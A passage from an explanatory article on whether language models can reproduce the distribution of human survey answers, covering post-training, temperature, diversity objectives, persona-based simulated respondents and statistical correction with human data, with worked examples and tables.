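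Training on example replies uses the mass-covering objective, yet the score fell at that stage for all three model sizes. Preference training, which teaches the model to favour the better of two replies, is derived from the penalised reward objective. It raised the scores of the two larger models. These scores are averages over all questions, so they don't show what happened on the most divisive ones. The measurement method also changed at the first of these stages, from token probabilities to written percentages.

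### Two changes at once

Because of that change, the post-trained model in each of the 13 pairs differs from its base version both in its training and in how Hu and colleagues obtained its answers. They justify the change with a check on several post-trained models, in which written percentages scored better than token probabilities every time. Many of the token-probability scores were far below zero, so using token probabilities throughout would have made post-training look much more harmful on average.

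Comparing each model at its best is defensible, because post-training enables a model to follow a request for percentages, and anyone simulating a survey can use that ability. But the percentages a model writes can differ from how often it gives each answer itself, so the comparison can't show how post-training changed those frequencies. Having base models write percentages too, perhaps with a few worked examples in the prompt, would help.

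Hu and colleagues tried to separate the effects with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, here the entropy of the model's prediction. They controlled for the dataset, the model family and the entropy of people's answers. Post-training lowered the model's normalised entropy by 0.11, and a one-unit increase in that entropy was associated with a score 15.60 points higher. The product of these two coefficients is the indirect effect, −1.74 points (the published coefficients are rounded). The direct effect, which covers all other ways post-training changed the score, was +6.46 points, so the total gain was 4.72 points.

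SimBench attributes the direct effect mostly to better instruction-following. But the direct effect also includes the switch to written percentages, which no control variable can remove because every post-trained model wrote percentages and no base model did. The indirect effect is an average over questions where extra entropy helps and questions where it hurts. For post-trained models, the entropy is that of the written percentages, not of the model's own answers.

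Other studies use the same method to measure the base and post-trained versions of a model. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) drew ten replies to each of 200 factual questions from both versions of Qwen3-14B, at temperature 1, and grouped replies that shared enough word pairs. The base model's replies fell into 9.26 groups on average and the post-trained model's into 3.58. Variety therefore fell even though the method was the same for both versions, but some groups may differ only in wording, and the experiment does not compare the replies with those of any population.

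Kang and colleagues come closer to measuring whether models match people. They took seven pairs of base and post-trained models and calculated the probability each model assigned to what a person actually wrote next in a conversation. The base models assigned human text about the same probability as their own replies, whereas the post-trained models assigned much higher probability to their own replies than to people's. This suggests that post-training moves a model away from how people write, though the study used conversations rather than survey answers and instructed only the post-trained models to simulate the user.

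### Centaur: training on human choices

Centaur is a version of Llama-3.1-70B further trained on Psych-101, a large collection of data from psychology experiments. Minitaur is the equivalent based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Hu and colleagues list both as base models, so they presumably read the models' answers from token probabilities, which makes the two easier to compare with the original base models than with the instruction-tuned ones.

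| Size | Base model | Instruction-tuned | Trained on experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4.12 | −0.15 | 14.50 |
| 70 billion | 1.21 | 16.56 | 8.54 |

The instruction-tuned models did best on questions where people agreed, and their scores fell as the entropy of people's answers rose. Centaur and Minitaur did worse on those questions but, like base models, improved as people became more divided. Near-uniform answers could again explain part of that improvement. They can't explain the overall scores, because a uniform model would average 0, so training on people's choices must have taught both models something about how people answer.

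Hu and colleagues think future training could combine the strengths of instruction tuning and training on experiments. Their discussion concentrates on the larger models, where instruction tuning scored 8 points higher. At the smaller size, training on experiments scored almost 15 points higher, and the smaller Minitaur even outscored the larger Centaur, which is hard to explain if simulation simply improves with scale.

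### Losses on religious and political groups

Hu and colleagues also compared how well the five highest-scoring models predicted the general population and specific groups on the same questions. Every model did worse on the groups, by 1.27 points (DeepSeek-V3) to 4.61 points (Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning).

| Attribute that defines the group | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Religiosity or religious practice | −9.91 |
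| Political affiliation or ideology | −4.97 |
| Religious affiliation | −4.83 |
| Income or social standing | −4.51 |
| Education | −2.55 |
| Age | −1.50 |
| Gender | −1.24 |

Hu and colleagues picked the questions on which groups differ most, so the losses on typical questions are probably smaller. The ranking is still informative, and it is consistent with the weak results on religion in Asian surveys.

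The losses don't show whether the models adjusted too little or too much when the prompt named a group. Suppose the public splits 50/50 on a question about prayer and very religious people split 80/20. A model that predicts 65/35 for the religious group has moved only halfway from the public's split to the group's, and one that predicts 95/5 has exaggerated the difference. Both predictions have a TV of 0.15 from the group's actual split, so they get the same score.

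## Raising variety with temperature and diversity objectives

Most recent post-trained models give answers that are too concentrated. The cheapest way to spread them out is to raise the temperature, which needs no retraining and no data about people. If a model gives option i the probability pᵢ, then at temperature T it chooses that option with probability

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

This is the formula that Santurkar and colleagues used to sharpen human shares. Temperatures above 1 flatten the shares instead.

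Changing the temperature does not change the ranking of the options. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and divides the results by their sum, and both steps keep the options in the same order. The ratio between two unequal probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ becomes (pᵢ/pⱼ)^(1/T), which approaches 1 as T rises but never reaches it. A model that favours the wrong option at temperature 1 therefore favours it at every temperature.

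### A model with the wrong favourite

Suppose 30 per cent of people choose the first of three options, 50 per cent the second and 20 per cent the third. A model gives these options probabilities of 90, 8 and 2 per cent.

| Temperature | Model's shares | Entropy (bits) | TV from the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.69, 0.21, 0.10 | 1.18 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.52, 0.28, 0.20 | 1.47 | 0.22 |
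| 8 | 0.42, 0.31, 0.26 | 1.56 | 0.19 |
| No limit (uniform) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.58 | 0.17 |

The population's entropy is 1.49 bits, so at temperature 4 the model's answers are almost as varied as people's. (In nats, the model's entropy is 1.02 and the population's is 1.03.) But entropy doesn't show that the model's most common answer is still the first option, or that 22 per cent of its answers would have to change option to match the public's.

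Higher temperatures reduce the TV further, but only towards 0.17, the uniform baseline's value. They do this by erasing the model's mistaken preference, without adding any information about the public.

Changing the temperature doesn't change the model's ranking of the options, which limits how closely its outputs can match the population. The model ranks the first option above the second, but people prefer the second by 20 percentage points. Any distribution that gives the first option at least as large a share as the second must be at least half that gap, 0.10, from the population. Shares of 40, 40 and 20 per cent would reach that minimum, but no temperature produces them from this model.

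If we swap the population's first two shares to make it 50/30/20, its entropy stays the same. The same model now starts at a TV of 0.40 and reaches 0.02 at temperature 4. Temperature T divides the logarithm of the ratio between any two options' probabilities by T, so it can match the population exactly only if the model ranks the options correctly and has exaggerated all these logarithms by the same factor.

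Raising the temperature can also make a good match worse. If people split 95/5 and a model splits 90/10, a temperature of 2 moves the model to 75/25 and increases its TV from 0.05 to 0.20. The same setting changes extremely concentrated models little. A model that gives one of two options a probability of 99.99 per cent still gives it 99 per cent at temperature 2.

### Answers longer than one token

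The proof covers a single choice among options, such as four answer letters. When a model writes out its answer, temperature applies to each token in turn, and its effect on the position taken in the finished text can be different.

Suppose a model starts its reply with "Personally" 80 per cent of the time and with "Honestly" 20 per cent of the time. After "Personally" it supports a proposal 70 per cent of the time, and after "Honestly" it always opposes the proposal. At temperature 1, 56 per cent of replies support the proposal. At temperature 2, the model starts with "Personally" two thirds of the time and then supports the proposal 60 per cent of the time, so support falls to 40 per cent. Raising the temperature keeps the ranking of the tokens the same at both steps, but changes the majority position from support to opposition.

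Applying the temperature to the probabilities of complete texts instead would at least preserve the ranking of the texts. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) explain in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* that this is impractical because normalizing the probabilities requires a sum over everything the model could write.

Cao and colleagues also measured how randomness builds up over a long text. They had base models from four families, with up to 72 billion parameters, continue Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. The models' entropy per token rose as they wrote, while the average surprisal per token of human text stayed level or fell slightly. The usual explanation is that each odd token joins the context for the next, so errors accumulate. On Wikipedia articles and stories, larger models were hardly better than small ones. A temperature above 1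 would add more odd tokens from the start.

A large vocabulary adds to the problem, because most of its tokens make no sense as an answer but still have some probability. Suppose four answer letters share 99 per cent of the probability equally, and 100,000 other tokens share the remaining 1 per cent. At temperature 2, the four letters together get only 6 per cent. Spreading the 1 per cent evenly is the worst case, so real losses are smaller. The loss affects anyone who samples replies freely, but not researchers who read off the letters' probabilities and rescale them.

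### Valid answers and popular answers

In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off between variety and sense in 14 models. They call a token valid if it can still lead to at least one acceptable answer, and they distinguish two properties a model should have.

A model has order calibration if it gives every valid token at least as much probability as any invalid one. It has shape calibration if it gives each token a probability proportional to the number of valid answers that begin with it. For example, four of the 50 valid answers to a request for a random US state begin with "New". Assuming that "New" and "Ohio" are single tokens, a shape-calibrated model gives "New" 8 per cent and "Ohio" 2 per cent. A shape-calibrated model is also order-calibrated, because it gives invalid tokens zero probability. But an order-calibrated model can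 still give far too much probability to a few valid tokens.

To test the model's ranking of tokens, the researchers made Qwen3.5-35B continue a story from many different tokens, and a judge model rated each result. After the opening word "In", the tokens "Obsidian", ranked 201st, and "Darth", ranked 35,007th, both led to good stories, but the token ranked 208th produced the non-word "Ineeded". Common sampling rules keep only the highest-ranked tokens, so they must either exclude good openings or include bad ones. The judge's ratings matched people's about 81 per cent of the time, so some of the apparent mixing of good and bad tokens may be judging error.

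Tests of the output distribution's shape used tasks with a known set of valid answers. In one, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct had to write three random digits, which should make all 1,000 sequences equally likely, but a few sequences were orders of magnitude more probable than the rest. Raising the temperature made rare sequences more common, but it also made invalid replies more likely. This trade-off got worse as the sequences got longer.

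Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a version of this result for models whose token probabilities fall by a constant factor from each rank to the next. For nearly every answer to be valid, the probabilities must fall so steeply that the top token gets almost all of the probability. This at least halves the share of valid answers that the model effectively uses at each position with two or more valid tokens, so after three such positions at most about an eighth remains.

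The results for US states were more encouraging. At each step, the researchers counted the valid next tokens and sampled from only that many of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's top-ranked tokens, without using information about which ones were valid. With a suitable temperature, this achieved full validity and full diversity. The model had therefore ranked valid tokens above invalid ones, and the usual sampling rules failed because they cut off the ranking in the wrong place.

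None of this brings a model closer to a population's opinions, because Banayeeanzade and colleagues assume that all valid answers are equally desirable. That assumption is right for random digits, but for a survey question, where every option is valid, it makes the uniform baseline the ideal. Their diversity score is the effective number of valid answers (the exponential of the entropy) divided by the actual number. On the water question, the uniform model would score 1. A model with exactly the public's shares would score 0.78, and so would the reversed model, which gets the public's opinions backwards.

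With free-text replies, the target would depend on how many ways each opinion can be phrased. If 30 valid replies support a proposal and 10 oppose it, a shape-calibrated model supports it 75 per cent of the time, whatever the public thinks. Better order calibration could still help to simulate a survey by allowing more variety without producing nonsense.

### Matching the entropy of the training data

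A base model's training text is a natural target for its output, and that target isn't uniform. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) tested how well three families of open base models (OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo) reproduce the variety of their training text. They gave each model the first few tokens of passages from the training data and compared the next few tokens it wrote with the originals.

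Their entropy measure accounts for similarity, so two continuations with nearly the same meaning add less variety than two unrelated ones. It also subtracts the variety that comes from the prompts. The exponential of this measure can be read as an effective number of distinct continuations. On 20,000 passages, this number was 339 for the training data and 297 for a one-billion-parameter OLMo model sampled at its own probabilities. All three families had less variety than their training data, as did versions with up to 7 billion parameters. These models therefore only roughly fit Sorensen and colleagues' expectation that a base model tends towards the frequencies in its training data.

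This seems to contradict Cao and colleagues, who found too much entropy in base models. The results may differ because the two studies measured different things. Cao and colleagues measured how unpredictable the exact tokens are in long texts, while Wu and Farnia measured how much the meaning varies, mostly in short texts. A text that drifts into nonsense could be very unpredictable without adding much variety of meaning.

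Wu and Farnia then raised OLMo's temperature to about 1.9, where the model's entropy matched that of the training data, but the two distributions still differed. An estimated 93 per cent of the model's output fell within the range of continuations found in the training data. The output was also less likely than the training text under an independent language model, with an average negative log-likelihood of 4.94 compared with 4.68. Some of the added variety therefore came from continuations unlike those in the data.

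As an alternative, they propose a projection, which looks for the smallest change that adds enough variety. The model first writes several equally weighted continuations for each prompt, ten in their main experiments. An algorithm then looks for the weights closest to equal that raise the entropy to a chosen level. The total weight of each prompt stays the same, so the added variety can't come from favouring some prompts over others.

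If P is the data's distribution, Q the model's and Q* the projection, and the required entropy equals that of the data, Wu and Farnia prove that

D(P, Q*) ≤ D(P, Q) − D(Q*, Q)

where D is a measure of distance such as the KL divergence. The projection therefore always ends up closer to the data, unless the model already had enough entropy and the projection leaves it unchanged.

For a single choice among options, projection and temperature are equivalent if D is the KL divergence and entropy has its ordinary definition. The closest distribution R with enough entropy minimises KL(R‖Q) − λH(R), where λ is the weight on entropy. This gives each option a share proportional to qᵢ^(1/(1+λ)), which is the temperature formula with T = 1 + λ. The theorem therefore applies to raising the temperature in this case. If a model's answers are less varied than the population's, raising the temperature never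 increases KL(P‖Q), as long as the entropy of the answers does not exceed the population's.

A temperature that brings the model closer to the population can still leave it far off. In the 30/50/20 example, the model reaches the population's entropy at a temperature of about 4.3. The KL divergence there has fallen from 1.51 bits to 0.16, but the TV is still 0.21. The uniform distribution is closer to the population than that, so matching the entropy does not identify the best temperature.

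Projection and temperature gave different results with longer texts and the similarity-based entropy. About 98 per cent of the projected output fell within the range of the training data, compared with 93 per cent of the higher-temperature output. The projected output had a negative log-likelihood of 3.71, which Wu and Farnia count as a further success because lower values indicate more plausible text. But matching the training data would require a value of 4.68. The projected output differed from that by 0.97 and the high-temperature output by only 0.26, so the projection matched the data less well on this measure.

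The theorem also assumes that the algorithm can produce the data's distribution. In practice, the algorithm can only reweight continuations that the model has generated, so it cannot add an answer that the sample lacks.

In a small test of how the projection changes individual answers, Wu and Farnia had a model complete the sentence "A vibrant city in Northern America is" 1,000 times and then reweighted the results.

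| City | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto | 0.206 | 0.177 |
| Vancouver | 0.198 | 0.137 |
| New York | 0.096 | 0.068 |
| Denver | 0.020 | 0.035 |
| Miami | 0.018 | 0.046 |

The effective number of different answers rose from 13 to 17. Miami also overtook Denver, and temperature alone could not have reversed their order in a single choice between the two. But the researchers did not ask people to name a city, so there is no reason to think the new order is closer to people's answers than the old one.

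### Choosing documents for variety or for proportion

Another approach changes the model's input instead of adjusting its probabilities. Many systems answer questions such as "What do guests think about breakfast?" by retrieving some reviews and having a language model summarise them. They usually pick the reviews most similar to the question, which can leave out minority opinions. *WARP* (Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that select documents for variety with methods that try to match the proportions of opinions.

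The 156 questions were about hotels, cars and Amazon's services for sellers. A language model had labelled each review on a seven-point scale from strongly negative to strongly positive, and the target was the distribution of these labels among all the reviews on a topic. Each method selected 5, 10 or 20 documents from 200 retrieved ones.

Three of the methods select for variety without using the target. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) avoids documents similar in meaning to those already chosen, and OpinionMMR does the same with the sentiment labels. A determinantal point process (DPP) also spreads its choices over the sentiment scale, but it scores the selection as a whole.

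Two other methods aim for the target proportions. The W₁ Minimizer repeatedly adds the document that brings the selection closest to the target in Wasserstein distance. WassRank OT allots places to each point on the scale in proportion to its share of the reviews, then fills them with documents.

Five language models compared the summary based on each selection with one based on ordinary retrieval, without being told which was which. A summary won if at least three of the five chose it, and many comparisons ended in a tie. The table gives the percentage of decided comparisons that each method won, with wins and losses in brackets.

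| Method | Aim | 5 documents | 10 documents | 20 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMR | Variety | 83% (39–8) | 70% (21–9) | 29% (5–12) |
| OpinionMMR | Variety | 82% (50–11) | 76% (25–8) | 33% (7–14) |
| DPP | Variety | 89% (54–7) | 88% (42–6) | 89% (25–3) |
| W₁ Minimizer | Proportion | 86% (51–8) | 80% (32–8) | 84% (27–5) |
| WassRank OT | Proportion | 70% (66–28) | 73% (75–28) | 92% (33–3) |

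MMR and OpinionMMR did well with 5 documents and badly with 20, while WassRank OT improved and the W₁ Minimizer stayed about level. The percentages for 20 documents are based on few decisions, only 17 out of 156 for MMR. WassRank OT's percentage rose even though it won half as often with 20 documents as with 5, because it lost far less often.

Selecting for variety and selecting for proportion give similar results when there are few documents, because most topics have only two or three common opinions. Suppose the reviews on a topic divide 60/30/10 between three opinions. With five documents, an even spread is 2, 2 and 1, and 3, 1 and 1 is as close as a selection can get to the right proportions. The two selections differ by one document, and their TVs from the reviews are 0.20 and 0.10. With 20 documents, an even spread is 7, 7 and 6, which has a TV of 0.25, whereas 12, 6 and 2 matches the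 reviews exactly. Thakur and colleagues add that once every opinion is represented, variety gives the methods little basis for choosing more documents, so they fall back on similarity to the question.

This can't be the whole reason for MMR's decline. On the hotel questions, its 20 documents were closer to the target than those from ordinary retrieval (a Wasserstein distance of 8.7 against 13.6, where the maximum is 60). Low relevance may partly explain the decline, since only 14 per cent of MMR's documents were about the topic in the question, compared with 40 per cent for ordinary retrieval. But W₁-MMR, a hybrid method that weighs relevance against the target proportions, reached only 19 per cent and still won 13 of its 15 decided comparisons with 20 documents, across all three subjects.

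DPP's steady results also show that a variety method can keep working as the number of documents grows. Thakur and colleagues attribute this to DPP covering each point on the sentiment scale when there is enough room. The instructions to the judges may also have helped, since asking which summary "more proportionally represents the full range of community opinions, including minority views" rewards both variety and proportionality.

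The researchers therefore had the summaries judged again on two separate criteria. Under one group of instructions, the judges received the true proportions and chose the summary whose emphasis fitted them better. Under the other, they chose the summary that covered more distinct viewpoints. These are the shares of all 156 questions on which each method beat ordinary retrieval, with five documents.

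| Method | Fits the proportions better | Covers more viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| W₁ Minimizer | 34% | 38% |
| DPP | 26% | 35% |
| OpinionMMR | 21% | 30% |
| MMR | 13% | 26% |
| Random selection | 16% | 13% |

MMR won twice as often as random selection when the judges looked for coverage, but slightly less often when they looked for the right proportions. The summaries were the same in both cases.

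The target in this study is the distribution of opinions in the reviews, but people with strong opinions are more likely to write reviews, so a summary can match the reviews perfectly and still misrepresent a hotel's guests. Thakur and colleagues point out that their methods take the target as an input, so the target could come from a survey of guests instead.

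## Simulated respondents with personas

Personas give a model some information about the people its answers should represent, whereas a higher temperature only spreads the answers out. A researcher describes many different people, has the model answer once as each of them, and pools the answers as if they came from a survey. According to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), this method accounted for 34 per cent of the papers in one review of research on language models and surveys.

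Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, named the method "silicon sampling" and tested it on GPT-3, an OpenAI base model. GPT-3 learned from internet text, whose writers are not a cross-section of American voters. If B is a person's background and V their vote, the model's overall vote shares combine its guess for each background, P(V|B), with the wrong mix of backgrounds. Argyle and colleagues therefore kept the model's guesses but took the mix, P(B), from a real survey:

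P(V) = Σ P(V|B) · P(B)

The researchers wrote a first-person backstory for each respondent to the American National Election Studies (ANES) survey. Each backstory included up to ten facts, such as race, age, party, ideology and churchgoing, and ended with "In 2016, I voted for" (or the relevant election year). The researchers then recorded GPT-3's probabilities for the two main candidates.

| Election | Republican share, survey | Republican share, GPT-3 | Agreement, everyone | Agreement, strong partisans | Agreement, independents |
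|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 85% | 97% | 59% |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 87% | 97% | 62% |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 89% | 97% | 53% |

Agreement is the share of respondents for whom GPT-3 picked the candidate they had reported voting for. To calculate it, Argyle and colleagues counted every probability above 0.50 as a Republican vote.

Strong partisans' votes are easy to predict because their backstories nearly reveal how they voted. For independents, GPT-3 did little better than chance. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) proposes fitting a simple model that predicts answers from demographics on some of the survey's respondents, then testing whether the language model predicts the remaining respondents' answers more accurately. Much earlier work omits this check.

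GPT-3 matched the answers of the most respondents in 2020, when its overall share was furthest from the survey's. Predicting individuals' answers well evidently doesn't guarantee the right overall shares.

In another test, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 a respondent's real answers to 11 questions and had it predict the twelfth. The associations between answers were about as strong as in the human data, with a mean difference of 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had models fill in the whole 2016 questionnaire with no human answers in the prompt. A classifier could tell the simulated questionnaires from real ones with over 99 per cent accuracy. Much of the realism in Argyle and colleagues' test may therefore have come from the human answers in each prompt.

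### Variance within groups and between groups

Suppose a population has two equal groups. A proposal is favoured by 70 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second, so 55 per cent favour it overall. If a model always gives each group's majority answer, simulated support is 100 per cent in the first group and 0 per cent in the second, or 50 per cent overall. The total is only 5 points too low because the group errors, 30 points too high and 40 points too low, mostly cancel.

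The spread of the pooled answers conceals the problem too. If "in favour" counts as 1 and "against" as 0, a group with a share p in favour has a variance of p(1 − p). The total variance is the average variance within the groups plus the variance of the groups' means:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | group)] + Var(E[Y | group])

| Answers | First group | Second group | Overall | Variance within | Variance between | Total variance |
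|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 40% | 55% | 0.2250 | 0.0225 | 0.2475 |
| Majority answer of each group | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| Same shares for both groups | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0.2475 | 0 | 0.2475 |
| "In favour" from everyone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Among the people, 91 per cent of the variance lies within the groups. The majority-answer model has almost the same total variance, but all of it lies between groups, because everyone in a group gives the same answer. The model with the same shares for both groups matches the pooled shares and variance exactly, so a researcher who checked only the pooled answers would find no error. But it shows no difference between the groups and is 15 percentage points off for each.

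Scoring a simulation by how often it agrees with individuals can favour a caricature that gives every member of a group the majority answer. Such a model agrees with 70 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second. A model that drew its answers at random from each group's true shares would agree with only 58 and 52 per cent, because two members of the same group often disagree.

Sampling settings can produce a milder version of the same distortion. Argyle and colleagues sampled text at a temperature of 0.7. If a model's probabilities matched the two groups exactly, this setting would turn 70 and 40 per cent into 77 and 36. The gap between the groups would grow from 30 points to 41, while the total would rise by only about 1.5 points.

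### Less variance than people, and in the wrong place

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) applied the method to ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, a post-trained model. They had it rate 16 groups on "feeling thermometers", which measure how warmly someone feels towards a group from 0 to 100. Their personas described 7,530 ANES respondents from 2016 and 2020. They simulated each respondent 30 times, collecting about 3.6 million ratings.

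The model's average ratings put the groups in roughly the right order, and each was within one standard deviation of the human average. That is a lenient test, since people's ratings vary a lot. But the simulated ratings varied less than people's, especially for racial and religious groups.

Splitting the respondents by party revealed larger errors. Simulated Democrats rated liberals higher and conservatives lower than real Democrats did, and simulated Republicans were also too extreme. These errors were 10 to 20 points on the thermometer. Answers also varied far too little within each party. ChatGPT's error was therefore similar to the majority-answer model's, but less severe.

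Bisbee and colleagues show how this could affect a study. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether the gap between partisans' feelings for their own party and for the other has changed since 2012. For a 99 per cent chance of detecting a change, the researcher would need to survey 33 partisans if the calculation used ChatGPT's ratings, but nearly ten times as many if it used the ANES ratings.

The two faults compound each other because the necessary sample size is roughly proportional to the square of the ratio of the standard deviation to the size of the change. ChatGPT's ratings had a standard deviation of 16.1 instead of 31.4, which makes the calculated sample too small by a factor of 3.8. They also implied a change of 12.5 points instead of 7.8, which makes it too small by a further factor of 2.6.

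The simulated data reproduced the associations between people's characteristics and their feelings less accurately than the average ratings. In regressions on the simulated data, 48 per cent of the coefficients differed significantly from those in the human data, and 32 per cent of these had the opposite sign. The same prompt also gave less extreme ratings in July 2023 than in April, after OpenAI had updated the model.

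GPT-3 was a base model and ChatGPT a post-trained one, so post-training could partly explain why the second study's results were much less encouraging. The studies also used different questions and measures, so comparing them doesn't establish that post-training was a cause.

In *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* (2025), Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues report strong bias and low variance in the models' answers, with the bias shifting unpredictably from topic to topic. They agree that researchers should be wary of simulated respondents, but disagree with the usual reason, that models favour certain social groups. In their 2024 preprint, quoted in veille-omega's *Les LLM ont-ils leur propre vision du monde ?* (2024), they call the small variance "the main driver" of the error patterns. They also say that social attributes barely move the answers from their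 central tendency.

A researcher could offset a consistently liberal model by adding conservative personas. But if the model's errors correspond to no group, there is no obvious persona to add, and changing the mix of personas won't fix them.

A model could make both this mistake and the seemingly conflicting one in the thermometer study, where party affiliation had too strong an effect on the simulated ratings. In that study, attributes other than party and ideology often had the wrong effect. A model may rely too much on a persona's politics and too little on the rest of the description.

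Commercial tests show the same contrast between overall results and subgroup results. Verasight, a polling company, sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result. In an early test that Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* summarises, simulated answers missed Donald Trump's overall approval rating by about 4 percentage points and his ratings within subgroups by more than 10 on average. The simulated answers did badly on new and less polarised questions. After a fourth study, which used the strongest method the company could devise, Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* concludes that simulations reproduce overall results on only a few prominent political questions.

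Newer models haven't removed the problem. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares a fast and a slow way of producing simulated samples with GPT-5.4. The fast one was at least as good, but both diverged meaningfully from the human samples.

Some results are more favourable, particularly when a study needs only a ranking. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method from PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive in which the model writes a free-text reply and software converts it to a rating. Across 57 surveys on personal-care products, the method reproduced people's ranking of the products with about 90 per cent of the reliability that people achieve when asked twice. A ranking needs only the averages to be in the right order, as they mostly were in ChatGPT's thermometer ratings.

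### More detailed personas

Describing simulated people more fully might make them less alike. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) tested how far this widens the range of opinions, using seven models and 100 open-ended questions that people had asked chatbots. Yao wrote 20 personas, each at four levels of detail, and compared them with a condition that had no persona.

- Role gives only an occupation, such as elementary school teacher.
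- Basic adds a name, age, race, gender and location.
- Mid adds education, income, marital status, religion and politics, for a total of about 60 words.
- Pro adds a life story of about 150 words.

The models answered in three settings: a single reply, a three-round interview with neutral follow-up questions, and a three-round discussion between five personas. Another model split the replies into separate statements of opinion. An embedding model then turned each statement into a list of numbers, so statements with similar meanings lay close together. Yao's main measure is the average distance between all pairs of statements. The results below are for single replies.

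| Model | None | Role | Basic | Mid | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.598 | 0.666 | 0.685 | 0.676 | 0.702 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.629 | 0.713 | 0.694 | 0.701 | 0.722 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.577 | 0.610 | 0.580 | 0.589 | 0.597 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.535 | 0.576 | 0.595 | 0.597 | 0.616 |
| Average of all seven | 0.599 | 0.659 | 0.652 | 0.655 | 0.672 |

On average, a one-sentence occupation produced 82 per cent of the gain that a full life story produced over no persona. Adding demographic details to the occupation sometimes reduced the range, most clearly for Gemini, Kimi and GPT-5.4 mini. Human judges who compared 42 pairs of replies also found the Role replies broader more often than the Basic ones (38 against 29 per cent of judgments), but the difference was not statistically significant.

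Yao suggests that an occupation calls up a wide range of associations, while a list of demographic attributes pushes the model towards a stereotype. This would be an example of what other researchers call identity flattening, in which a model makes the members of a group too alike. In the two-group example, this flattening removes variance within the group.

Using more personas helped more than describing each one at length. Yao divided the 20 personas into four sets of five and grouped similar opinions into clusters. Between 59 and 82 per cent of the clusters in one set had no close match in another, compared with about 30 per cent when Yao split one condition's answers at random.

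Interviews and discussions both produced a wider range of opinions than single replies, but the opinions partly differed between the two settings. On average, 79 per cent of the clusters from one setting had no close match in the other, about 50 percentage points more than in the random split. Discussion weakened the effect of the personas. Full life stories raised the number of distinct categories of opinion by 82 per cent in interviews and 46 per cent in single replies, but by only 15 per cent in discussions, where the simulated people could read each other's answers.

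Raising the temperature and instructing the models to consider diverse perspectives both had almost no effect. But Yao's "high" temperature was 1.0, up from a default of 0.7. A temperature of 1.0 leaves a model's probabilities unchanged, and only higher values flatten them, so the experiment removed the sharpening caused by the default but did not test flattening.

Yao measured the range of the answers but didn't compare them with any population's. The 20 personas aren't a representative sample of Americans, and Yao doesn't claim that they are. The distance measure also couldn't detect wrong proportions. If a share p of the statements express one opinion and the rest express another at a distance d from it, the average distance is about 2p(1 − p)d, which is the same for an 80/20 split as for a 20/80 split. In the two-group example, the majority-answer model would score 0.500d and the people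 0.495d, so the model would seem slightly more diverse than the public even though its answers are a caricature.

Some of the questions also ask for only one side of an argument, such as what is wrong with capitalism. Varied answers to such a question may all be reasons for the same position. Yao calls broad coverage "a prerequisite for, though not a guarantee of, faithful simulation" and warns that the measures could reward implausible opinions.

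### Correcting the shares with human data

Testing whether demographic descriptions improve the match requires human answers. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla and colleagues compared 15 models with three surveys: OpinionQA, the World Values Survey and a worldwide survey of attitudes to science and health. They obtained the shares of each model's answers by sampling five answers to one prompt, taking one answer to each of five paraphrases, or having the model write percentages. The table gives average alignment scores, out of 100, for the strongest model from each of five families.

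| Source of the shares | No demographics | With demographics | No demographics, corrected | With demographics, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five answers to one prompt | 64.0 | 64.0 | 84.6 | 84.7 |
| Answers to five paraphrases | 64.1 | 66.4 | 84.6 | 84.8 |
| Written percentages | 80.1 | 81.1 | 85.1 | 86.2 |

Describing the demographic group made little difference on average and lowered the score in many cases. A simple statistical correction helped much more.

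For a set of training questions, the researchers paired the model's share for each option with the human share. If a model gives four options 60, 20, 20 and 0 per cent and people give them 25, 50, 10 and 15, the pairs are (60, 25), (20, 50), (20, 10) and (0, 15). The researchers fitted a regression to many such pairs to predict the human share from the model's. They then applied it to new questions and rescaled the results to add up to 100 per cent.

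The correction improved the match in 94.8 per cent of the settings, and the average gain across all settings was 16.3 per cent. Where it reduced the match, the average loss was 4.1 per cent. One to ten human distributions were enough to fit a useful correction.

But the rule adjusts each share based only on its size. In the example, it must give the same corrected share to the two options at 20 per cent, although one is five times as popular as the other. If the rule keeps the options in the same order, it can't correct a wrong ranking, and neither can temperature. The human data mainly determine how much to flatten the shares.

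In some settings the rule may have discarded the model's answers. On the World Values Survey, without demographics in the prompt, nine of the 15 corrected scores were exactly 80.3, although the uncorrected scores had ranged from 46.5 to 75.3. The most likely explanation is that the regression gave every option the same share, in which case 80.3 is the score of the uniform baseline. Some of the gain may also come from smoothing out noise, because with only five sampled answers each share must be a multiple of 20 per cent.

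The correction improved the match for some demographic groups and worsened it for others, so a better average score doesn't show that the match improved for a particular group.

### Building groups from public statistics

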